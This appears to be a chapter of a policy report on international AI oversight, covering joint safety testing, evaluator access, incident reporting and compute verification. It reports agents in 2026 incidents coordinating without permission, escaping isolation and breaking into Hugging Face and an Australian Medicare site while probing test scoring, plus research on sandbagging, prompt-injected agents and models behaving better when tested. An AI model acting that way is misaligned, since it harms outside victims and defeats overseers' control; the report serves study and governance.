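### Joint tests across countries

Governments that agree on a threshold still need their tests to give the same result for the same model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science works on this problem. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the Network's members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The Network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and Digital Watch's *Global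 network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that the UK became its coordinator around the time it changed its name.

In February 2025, the Network's second joint test examined whether safeguards work outside English. Members prepared more than 6,000 translated prompts, Singapore ran them on two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and people in the participating countries graded the replies. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were usually slightly weaker in the other nine languages, though within about 10 to 15% of the English results.

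The replies also differed in ways that a score may not show. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to avoid a direct refusal, which would have been impolite. In Malay, Telugu and several other languages, they sometimes gave a warning and then supplied part of the harmful instructions. Graders in different countries need a common rule for such cases, or they will count them differently.

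#### Testing agents

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of the third and largest test. Nine members took part. The United States was not one of them, but the testers used its institute's version of one of the hacking tests.

Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of private information, which covered nine languages. In some tasks, an agent opened a file and found a planted instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passed if the trick failed and it didn't refuse the user's legitimate request. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the better model's highest pass rate in any language was about 57%, and the other's was about 35%. Even the best combinations of model and risk reached only 60 to 70%, compared with about 99% in an earlier test of chatbots. The comparison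 is rough because the models and tasks differed, but it suggests that a model that is safe in conversation may not be safe as an agent.

The testers also checked whether AI models could do the grading. The two AI judges disagreed with people in about 23% and 28% of cases on average, and were usually more lenient. In one task, the judges classed a user's request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In Mandarin, both judges were stricter than people. If a treaty relied on automatic grading, a model could pass in one language and fail in another for the same behaviour.

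Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the hacking tests on two other models, with ten attempts at each task. They changed one setting at a time to see which settings affected the score. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process before being stopped made almost no difference. The choice of test mattered most, since both models did much worse on 40 professional-level puzzles than on an easier set of 79.

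The testers also found faults in the simulated computers in 13 to 40% of the tasks that the models failed. Faults this common could determine whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose a treaty sets its limit at 50 of 100 tasks, and a model solves 45. If faults affected 40% of its 55 failures, or 22 tasks, the model would need to solve only five of those on working machines to reach the limit.

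These exercises were practice in measurement, using fraud, leaks and hacking puzzles. The Network has not shown that its members would agree about a frontier model's ability to help make a pathogen. In 2026 it completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, and the signatories of the Paris Declaration recognised the Network's role in making results comparable, according to the text from the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

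### What an outside evaluator needs

An evaluator who can use only the public version of a model may learn little about how dangerous it is. If the model refuses to discuss a virus, the evaluator has tested the refusal and still doesn't know what the model knows. Someone who steals the weights may be able to remove the refusal in days. A serious evaluation therefore needs:

- the model before release, with enough time to test it
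- a version without the usual refusals
- the agent's written reasoning and a full record of its actions
- permission to retrain the model and give it tools, as a determined attacker would
- freedom to publish the results

Seah and colleagues explain that testers need the full record because an agent may reason its way towards something harmful and then fail for a technical reason. A tester who looked only at the outcome would call it safe. Some test material should not be published, because a list of good questions about biological weapons is itself useful to an attacker. Canada's institute proposes that evaluators disclose their aims and methods but withhold such material.

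In most countries, developers decide whether to give outside testers access to their models. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let the U.S. AI Safety Institute test their models before and after release, but the agreements were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). Under an executive order of June 2026, American agencies must design another voluntary scheme, with up to 30 days of access before release.

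A developer's own government can also restrict testing by other countries, as Britain found in 2026. The Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share unreleased models with Britain's institute, then reversed the decision in October, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*. Britain's AI minister was confident that testing would continue, but said a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. If the best-funded testing institute in the world can lose access this way, smaller countries will need a written commitment from the American government as well as from the companies.

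### How the measurements fail

Even a tester with full access may have no test that is hard enough. METR measures an agent's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. This works only if the set of tasks includes some that the agent usually fails. In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that it can't reliably measure above that level with its current tasks.

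Suppose a treaty set a time-horizon limit of 40 hours, about one working week. If the horizon doubles every four to seven months, it would grow from 16 hours to 40 in five to nine months, and METR's current tasks could not show when a model crossed the limit. Longer tasks are expensive to prepare because skilled people must first do them to establish how long they take. An agreement should therefore include funding for the next set of tests before the current set can no longer measure new models.

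A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In *AI Sandbagging*, van der Weij and colleagues (2024) instructed two leading models of the time to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects, and the models did so while keeping up their scores on harmless ones. This shows that a model can hide an ability when told to, but not that it would do so unprompted.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules in secret, and the rate at which it did so in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the researchers also found that models broke the rules less often when they believed someone was testing them, so part of the improvement may disappear in ordinary use.

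Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly detected the official emissions test and reduced pollution until it was over. American researchers noticed that emissions were higher on ordinary roads when they measured the exhaust there. The equivalent for AI is to monitor agents at work and compare their behaviour with the test results, which requires access to records that only the developer and its customers have. Compute thresholds are a useful backstop because a model can't reduce the computation used to train it.

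Finally, developers set many of their own limits and judge whether their models stay within them. Under the Code of Practice, each company writes its own risk tiers and decides which risks are acceptable. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* stresses that the company has to do this in advance, which is better than choosing a limit after seeing the score. But a company that expects its next model to score 60% can still set the limit at 70%. The Code also requires outside evaluators in many cases, but a company can go ahead without them if it searches for qualified ones and finds none.

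Governments could take over testing before they are ready to set thresholds. Each developer would submit its own thresholds to an outside evaluator before training ends, and the evaluator would publish them alongside the model's score. The developer could still choose a weak threshold or change it later, but everyone could see that it had done so.

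## Reporting incidents across borders

The two best-documented AI incidents of 2026, the break-ins at Hugging Face and at an Australian government website, began during internal work at OpenAI. No regulator was monitoring that work, so other countries could learn what had happened only if OpenAI or the victims told them.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. The agents were supposed to work separately, without open access to the internet. They found a way to exchange messages, got online and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, while looking for ways to cheat on the test. Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

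| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alarm goes off, but staff on call advise that the test need not stop |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over some of its internal software, makes repairs and resumes testing |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
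| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–20 July | Another alarm leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish separate reports |
| 21 September | The UN's scientific panel publishes its brief |

Published accounts give different dates for the incident, mostly because they cover different periods. Global Issues, reporting on the UN panel's brief, put the hack "between May and July". In May, OpenAI's agents used Hugging Face logins that strangers had left exposed online, but OpenAI says it has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers 26 June to 13 July, but mostly examines the last week of that period.

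OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 16 July, according to the timeline summarised in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), or on 17 July, according to OpenAI's report. OpenAI was asking, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its own data.

Hugging Face learned on 20 July that OpenAI's models were responsible for the break-in, nine days after it began. (Tom's Hardware rounds this up in its headline, *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.) By then Hugging Face had gone to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Almost all of the delay was in noticing the break-in, because OpenAI told Hugging Face about a day after the alarm.

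People at OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks earlier. According to the company's report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages in early July. A legal deadline that starts when a company "becomes aware" of an incident would have helped little here, because the people who would have had to report the incident did not know there was one.

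The first accounts also needed correcting. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had been looking for the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. Hugging Face corrected its own account of the attack's length and then, on 30 July, of the role of other organisations, as Dubach describes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Dubach thinks Hugging Face was right to claim no more in its first notice than it knew at the time.

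Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, received over a thousand full transcripts and took no payment. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that, apart from the removals they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

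The investigation's narrow scope is a more serious limit. OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and its own handling of the incident was out of scope. Their report therefore can't explain why the warnings of May and June didn't stop the tests, which is what another laboratory would most need to know. METR has since called for investigations that trace the root causes and check whether the developer's planned fixes would work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR accepts that such investigations could take months and suggests starting with narrower ones.

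### The Medicare breach

In June, OpenAI gave an experimental model a research task about spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. When the model couldn't find the figures, it broke into the statistics website of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. It reached internal files and aggregate statistics, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened any patient's records.

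Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts 84 days between the agent getting in on 18 June and OpenAI notifying the government on 10 September. The first date is in American time and the second in Australian time, so the gap is 83 days in any single time zone. An international reporting form should ask for times in UTC to avoid this discrepancy.

Documents that the government gave to parliament in November show how long each step took. The table uses Australian dates from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

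| Delay | From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI notices | 19 June | 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 |
| OpenAI tells the agency | 12 August at the latest | 10 September | At least 29 |
| The agency confirms the flaw | 10 September | 15 September | 5 |
| The prime minister's office hears | 15 September | 19 September | 4 |

Detecting the breach took longer than any other step. OpenAI found it only because the Hugging Face incident had prompted the company to review billions of old agent runs. A stricter deadline for telling the government would not have sped up detection.

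OpenAI's delay in notifying Australia is harder to excuse. The company said it had been "validating and investigating the facts" (ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). But Australia's deputy prime minister met Sam Altman in early September, about a week before the formal notice (HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*). At a Sydney hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026).

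The government then added to the delay. OpenAI's email, sent at 2.42 in the morning to an address for security tips from the public, went unread until the following afternoon. The agency took the website offline on the evening of 15 September. The flaw had by then stayed open for 88 days after the agent found it, during which anyone else who found it could also have used it.

The email also turned out to be wrong in saying there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords. A briefing for the responsible minister repeated this claim on 18 September. Eleven days later OpenAI said that the model had accessed credentials, and that its models had entered the systems of three other Australian agencies (Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026)). Early notice is still useful, but the recipient should mark such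 statements as provisional and ask for an update on a fixed date.

Other laboratories have disclosed incidents. On 30 July Anthropic said that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests, after someone had given them internet access by mistake. Sibenco (2026) lists this alongside a report by Britain's AI Security Institute on 4 August. OpenAI published six more cases in September. All these organisations chose to look for incidents and publish what they found, so a laboratory that has disclosed nothing may have had no incidents or not looked for them.

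### The nuclear precedent

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing to other countries for more than two days. On the morning of 28 April, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark power station in Sweden, over a thousand kilometres away, and Swedish officials worked out that the source was abroad. The Soviet government confirmed the accident that evening.

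States adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion, and it came into force a month later. This was unusually fast for a treaty, partly because the negotiators could build on voluntary guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had published in 1985.

The convention works as follows:

1. **Trigger:** An accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release may cross a border in an amount that could matter for safety in another state.
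2. **Notice:** The state where it happened must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and any states that may be affected, giving the time, place and nature of the accident.
3. **Details:** It must then supply what it knows about the cause, the release, the weather and the protective measures it plans, and keep this up to date.
4. **Contacts:** Every member names a contact point that is available at all hours.

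Under the treaty, a state reports the likely cause of an incident rather than a proven one, and its first notice is expected to be incomplete. The state can't wait until it has finished investigating, as OpenAI did with Australia.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident has several gaps. It requires states to report accidents "forthwith" but sets no deadline in hours. It exempts accidents with nuclear weapons, though the five recognised nuclear powers promised to report them voluntarily. States need not report a near miss that releases nothing, nobody inspects, and there is no penalty for failing to report. The state responsible also judges for itself whether an accident is serious enough to report. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. The evidence pointed to the southern Urals, but Russia denied being the source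 and no state ever gave notice. A lawyer could argue that no state was required to, because the levels in Europe were harmless.

AI incidents are harder to detect from outside than radiation, which Sweden and the rest of Europe could measure once it reached them. Hugging Face detected the agents on its own systems, much as Forsmark detected the radiation, but the Australian agency noticed nothing for 83 days and might never have known if OpenAI hadn't written to it. An AI treaty modelled on the nuclear one would therefore depend much more on the honesty of the party at fault.

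### European deadlines and the OECD's form

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the largest models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for its signatories to file a first report, counted from when the company learns its model was involved.

| Incident | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
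| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

On this timetable, OpenAI would have had until 25 July to report the Hugging Face breach and until 17 August to report the Medicare breach, over three weeks before it wrote to Australia. Lawyers could dispute whether the Code covers an experimental model that was never for sale. Even if it does, the report would have gone to the AI Office in Brussels, and the Code does not require the company or the Office to pass it on to the Australian government.

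*Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (OECD, 2025) lists 29 items for an incident report, seven of them mandatory. The items cover the harm, the people affected, the system, its data and its task. The framework is voluntary and sets no deadline. It is meant to let officials compare reports from different countries, which they cannot do if each country asks different questions.

The two approaches complement each other fairly well, since the Code sets out when to report an incident and the OECD's form sets out what to include. Neither specifies how a warning should reach a victim in another country.

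### Designing the duty

**The trigger** for reporting should include specific events as well as harm. The OECD distinguishes an incident, which has caused harm, from a hazard, which could plausibly lead to it. The Medicare breach might count only as a hazard, because OpenAI found no sign that anyone had lost money, health or private data. A better list could draw on the internal triggers OpenAI is writing for agents that try to get past their limits, coordinate without permission or defeat another organisation's security. An employee can recognise any of these without first estimating the damage.

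The deadline needs two parts, one for detecting an incident and one for reporting it. EU cybersecurity law already requires important companies to send a warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. A similar rule would have addressed the 29 days OpenAI took to report the incident after noticing it. To address the 54 days before OpenAI noticed, governments would have to require developers to review their records. If a company had to check every agent run within seven days and report within one day of suspecting a problem, the victim would hear within eight days, as long as the check worked.

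The owner of the affected system should be notified first, because only the owner can fix the vulnerability. The developer's government and the victim's government should be notified at the same time. Each country needs one contact point that is staffed day and night, as the nuclear convention requires. The channel that the United States and China agreed on in September could serve those two governments, but it does not include Australia.

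How much an incident report should disclose depends on who will read it. Publishing details of a flaw before anyone has fixed it helps attackers, and Australia's home affairs minister said that attackers now exploit a new flaw within about ten hours, down from two and a half years in the past. OpenAI's framework for public reporting, issued on 16 September, puts cases that affect a third party on a "Slow Track". The third party should be told promptly, even when caution about publication is reasonable. One solution is to write two versions, a technical one for those who must make repairs and a short public one with a fixed release date.

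Employees need another way to report an incident that their company decides isn't worth reporting. If an engineer on call on 27 June had disagreed with the advice to let the test continue, she would have needed a regulator who could read technical evidence, and protection from dismissal even if she turned out to be wrong. The Paris Declaration promises whistleblower channels for concerns raised on "reasonable grounds", which is the right standard. The protection should also cover an employee who reports to another member's regulator, because her own government may want the incident kept quiet.

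Near misses can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt. In 1974 a United Airlines crew nearly hit a ridge near Washington after misreading an approach procedure. The airline warned only its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake, and all 92 people on board died. The United States then set up a confidential reporting system, which NASA runs so that pilots don't have to report to the regulator that licenses them.

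AI agents run billions of times, so a duty to report every oddity would bury the few that matter, a problem aviation doesn't have. Developers could instead report each case in which an agent gets past a security barrier, and send monthly totals of failed attempts. Under that rule, the events of late June at OpenAI would have qualified for an individual report two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. No one can say whether a report would have prevented the attack, but it would have allowed an outsider to ask why the tests were continuing.

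### How reporting fails, and the signs

Under-reporting is the hardest failure to see because the evidence is missing. An overseer can estimate it by comparing developers' reports with victims' reports, a method biologists use to count fish. If developers report 40 incidents in a year, victims report 30, and 12 appear on both lists, then developers have reported 40% of the incidents that victims reported. If they report the same share of all incidents, the total is 40 ÷ 0.4, or 100, and they have left out 60. The true total is probably higher, because developers are more likely to report an incident that the victim has noticed.

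Late reports are easier to find if every form asks when the incident happened and when the company became aware of it. Australian auditors found late reports this way at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Over seven years, it reported 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator, 117 of them at least 50 days after learning of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. The agency was already legally required to report such breaches, but governments, like companies, soon treat a deadline as optional if nobody enforces it.

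Mismatched definitions create another kind of gap. California's 2025 law on frontier AI counts loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. Europe's Code covers serious cybersecurity breaches even if nobody is hurt, and the Paris Declaration uses the term "AI control incidents" without defining it. An event could therefore appear in the European figures but not the Californian ones, and a reader might conclude that Californian laboratories were safer. The overseer can check how much the statistics will differ for this reason by sending all members the same twenty case descriptions each year and comparing which ones they would report.

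Companies that fear liability have a reason to delay reporting until they are certain of the facts or have consulted their lawyers. In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review that proposed mandatory reporting within a set time, with some protection from penalties for companies that report promptly. The review also proposed considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. Such an offence could discourage reporting if companies think their reports will be used to prosecute them. American aviation offers pilots narrower protection. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it, but not if it involved a crime or an accident.

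A similar rule for AI could stop prosecutors from using the report itself as evidence but still let them use the company's logs. The victim could still sue. If most reports came in only after a victim or a journalist had gone public, an overseer would know that fear was deterring companies from reporting. The Hugging Face case looks bad by that measure, and the Medicare case looks better despite its delays.

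Secrecy about security is sometimes justified, so governments as well as companies use security as an excuse to withhold information. On 18 September an Australian official wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach without mutual agreement. The prime minister announced the breach six days later, so the request did little harm. But a less open government could have kept the breach secret for years, and other countries running the same software would not have known to check it.

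Wijk and colleagues' statement about redactions is a useful model because outsiders who had seen the hidden material told readers whether it mattered. An overseer could require such a statement with every report and also ask what the investigators were not allowed to examine. If they were not allowed to examine the company's own decisions, as happened at OpenAI, someone else still has to investigate those decisions.

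## Verifying that states and companies comply

The thresholds and incident reports described so far depend mostly on developers telling the truth about themselves. People who want outside checks usually propose an agency like the IAEA, whose inspectors visit nuclear plants. A News reported that Norway's prime minister made this comparison in September, when Norway and Finland asked for an institution that could make verification possible. How well the comparison fits depends on whether AI has anything inspectors can count, as they count uranium.

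### How nuclear safeguards work

The IAEA calls its checks safeguards. Their purpose is to detect, early enough to matter, whether a state has moved nuclear material from peaceful use into weapons. They work as follows:

1. **Declaration:** The state reports all the nuclear material it holds and then every change. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* lists the forms, which include an initial report, inventory change reports and a material balance report.
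2. **Accounting:** The IAEA checks the books. What a plant held at the start of the year, plus what came in, minus what went out, should match what is there at the end.
3. **Inspection:** Inspectors weigh and sample the material themselves. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved it.
4. **Conclusion:** The IAEA decides whether its checks were good enough to have caught a serious diversion.
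5. **Referral:** If a state has broken its agreement, the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors can report it to the UN Security Council.

The IAEA judges its checks against a quantity goal and a time goal. The quantity goal is to detect the loss of about enough material for one bomb, which the agency puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the time goal depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into weapon parts if everything else were ready. The goal is one month for separated plutonium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium.

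Nuclear safeguards take a lot of work. In 2014 the IAEA carried out more than 2,700 inspections and design checks, processed almost a million accounting entries and had over 23,000 seals in place (IAEA, 2015). It spent about €163 million on safeguards that year.

Accounting for nuclear material is never exact. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its measurements are accurate to 1%, its records could be wrong by 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs, even if nobody has stolen any. Large plants therefore need cameras and seals as well as measurements.

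Inspectors also learn little about undeclared material by checking declared material. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site where the IAEA routinely inspected declared material. The agency's Additional Protocol of 1997 gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it.

The biggest difficulty in comparing an AI agency to the IAEA is who gets inspected. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states, which include the United States and China, admit inspectors only to selected facilities under voluntary offers (Nuclear Engineering International, *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*). The IAEA mostly checks that other countries don't acquire nuclear weapons, whereas an AI agency would have to do its most important work inside the United States and China.

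### The Baruch Plan

The first proposal for nuclear control was much more ambitious than the IAEA. In early 1946 a group of American officials and scientists concluded that inspection alone would fail, because a state could legally do most of the work towards a bomb and call it civilian power. They wanted an international authority to own or manage the dangerous stages of that work.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed, presented the plan to the UN in June 1946. He added that no state should be able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The Soviet Union refused to give up the veto and wanted the American bombs destroyed before any controls began. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further, because the Soviet Union could block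 it in the Security Council.

The present system grew slowly from a less ambitious idea. The IAEA opened in 1957, 11 years after Baruch's speech, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. The Additional Protocol added wider inspection rights in 1997, 51 years after the speech. By then the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and several states outside the treaty had built bombs.

The IAEA's existence is somewhat encouraging for supporters of a world AI agency, but its timeline is not. Even if the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles only every seven months, it would double almost 19 times during a similar 11-year wait.

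### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors and requires no regular proof of compliance. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme to tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which the government blamed on contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but had no right to inspect the site, and Russia did not admit the programme existed until 1992.

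From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The United States rejected the text in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. Both arguments have recurred in discussions of AI. Germs are small and copy themselves, and a vaccine plant can look much like a weapons plant. A finished AI model is similarly easy to copy and has both peaceful and hostile uses. However, the machines that produce the most advanced models are large and expensive, and only a few firms can make their chips.

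### What inspectors could count

Nuclear inspectors can often check compliance with an instrument. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked almost the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart with a neutron detector, which picked up the difference in how their warheads were arranged. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nobody has an equivalent instrument for AI that could reveal a harmful outcome before it happens. Inspectors would have to measure the resources needed to build a model and leave its behaviour to separate tests.

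AI chips are the closest equivalent to uranium in nuclear oversight. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. Researchers using public information had traced 15.7 million of them to a company, but had matched only 15% to a building. New chips are easier to track because few firms make them and only three make the special memory they need.

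Large data centres can be identified in satellite images by their cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, this works well for sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips. Below that, the smaller the site, the more it looks like an ordinary commercial building. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to identify smaller sites.

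Electricity meters show how heavily a site's computers are being used but not whether they are training AI, because a climate simulation also draws steady power. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no published figure for how often a power-based test would mistake other work for AI training. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* mentions early results in which patterns of electricity use helped to distinguish the two, and suggests trials in working data centres.

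Inspectors can use training records to check how a model was trained. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals, along with a list of the data used between them. An inspector picks one interval, repeats that part of the training and checks that the result matches the next saved copy. Repeating a few random intervals takes far less computation than repeating the whole run.

An inspector could combine these much as the IAEA accounts for nuclear material, though a lower limit would require more exact accounts. A site with 10,000 of the 2023 chips described earlier can do about 10²⁵ FLOP in a month. If inspectors confirmed what 95% of that was for, the remaining 5% would be about 5 × 10²³ FLOP a month. At that rate, it would take 16 years to reach a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP but less than two months to reach one of 10²⁴.

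The time goal changes in the same way. The table shows how long a site would take to exceed a limit if it used all its chips on a single model.

| Limit | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 290 days | 29 days |

Monthly visits would suit a site with 10,000 chips and a training limit of 10²⁶ operations. In most of the other cases, training would finish before the next visit, so the agency would need instruments permanently installed at the site.

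### Inspectors, meters and secure tests

The simplest proposal is that states declare their large data centres and let inspectors in. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how inspectors could count the chips and install cameras to show that none leave. They think this could start immediately. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, sketches a version in which the United States and China must each announce any training run above an agreed size. A joint secretariat would compare the records with the chip inventories and ask for access if they didn't match. Neither country would have to stop developing AI, which makes the agreement easier to accept than a ban but also less protective.

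Other proposals build the monitoring into the hardware. The one closest to use checks a chip's location. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. Because no signal travels faster than light, an answer within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost under $1 million over several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes trying this on chips that the United States has sold abroad. The trial would help enforce existing export rules and show whether the method could later support a treaty.

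Measuring how much a chip computes is harder. The H100 already has counters, but NVIDIA built them for finding faults, not for proving compliance to a distrustful foreign government. A reliable meter would take 18 months to four years to develop, according to estimates in Ansari's review, and it would take another four years for enough of the world's chips to have one. If work began at the end of 2026, the meters would come into wide use sometime between about 2032 and the end of 2034.

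Devices separate from the chips might be ready sooner. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers sensors that record power use and taps on the cables between chips. Both could be added to existing machines, although the best versions of the taps need redesigned hardware. The engineering firm Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot system that taps the network of a single rack of chips and repeats the rack's computations. A rack is a very small fraction of a frontier data centre.

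A third group of methods would let a foreign government test a model without getting a copy. An isolated part of the chip runs only a program that both sides have approved, and it releases only the test score. To confirm that the developer has supplied the right model, the system compares a digital fingerprint of the model under test with that of the model in service. Ansari reports that the H100's version of this isolation can't yet cover a job spread over several chips, whereas frontier training uses thousands. The isolation also has to withstand a government that owns the building where the chips are kept, which is a much tougher opponent than an ordinary hacker.

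The table draws mainly on the assessments by Ansari and by Baker and colleagues.

| Check | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors counting chips | Whether the declared chips are there | Ready, if the host opens the door |
| Satellite images and power records | That a large site exists and is busy | Ready for large sites |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Whatever the staff know and will say | Mostly ready, but nobody knows how well it would work |
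| Location by signal delay | Roughly where a chip is | Close to ready |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Whether the developer's records are true | Needs research |
| Secure testing | Whether a model passes an agreed test | Needs research for the largest models |
| Meters inside chips | How much computing a chip has done | Years away |

Apart from satellite images, most checks that are ready to use require people on site or cooperation from the site's staff. Scher and Thiergart say that access can often replace missing technology. A government that wants to start verification now has to accept more intrusion than one that can wait until the 2030s.

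### Companies and their governments

The IAEA deals with states, and each state is responsible for its own companies. An AI agency would probably need the same arrangement. National regulators would collect records from laboratories and cloud providers, and the agency would check the regulators' work.

Fortune (2026) reported in July that American AI laboratories sought a government-backed way to confirm that their rivals were slowing down too. In September several of them signed a voluntary accord at the White House and agreed to work with "independent auditors", according to The Standard's *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data center expansion*. The auditors are supposed to assess whether systems work as their designers intended. Their audits could catch a badly behaved AI agent, but they don't let the US or Chinese government verify what companies in the other country are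 training.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote it for the United States and China to sign first and other states to join. Its main rules, as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) sets them out, are these:

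- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or give an existing model more than 10²³ FLOP of further training.
- New training above 10²² FLOP needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and a joint technical body can pause it.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must move to a monitored facility.
- The technical body tracks new chips from the factory onwards.
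- States restrict research that would make superintelligence easier to build or the rules harder to check.

A council, initially made up of the two governments, would decide unanimously. As a last resort, the draft would allow narrow cyber or military attacks on a site developing superintelligence.

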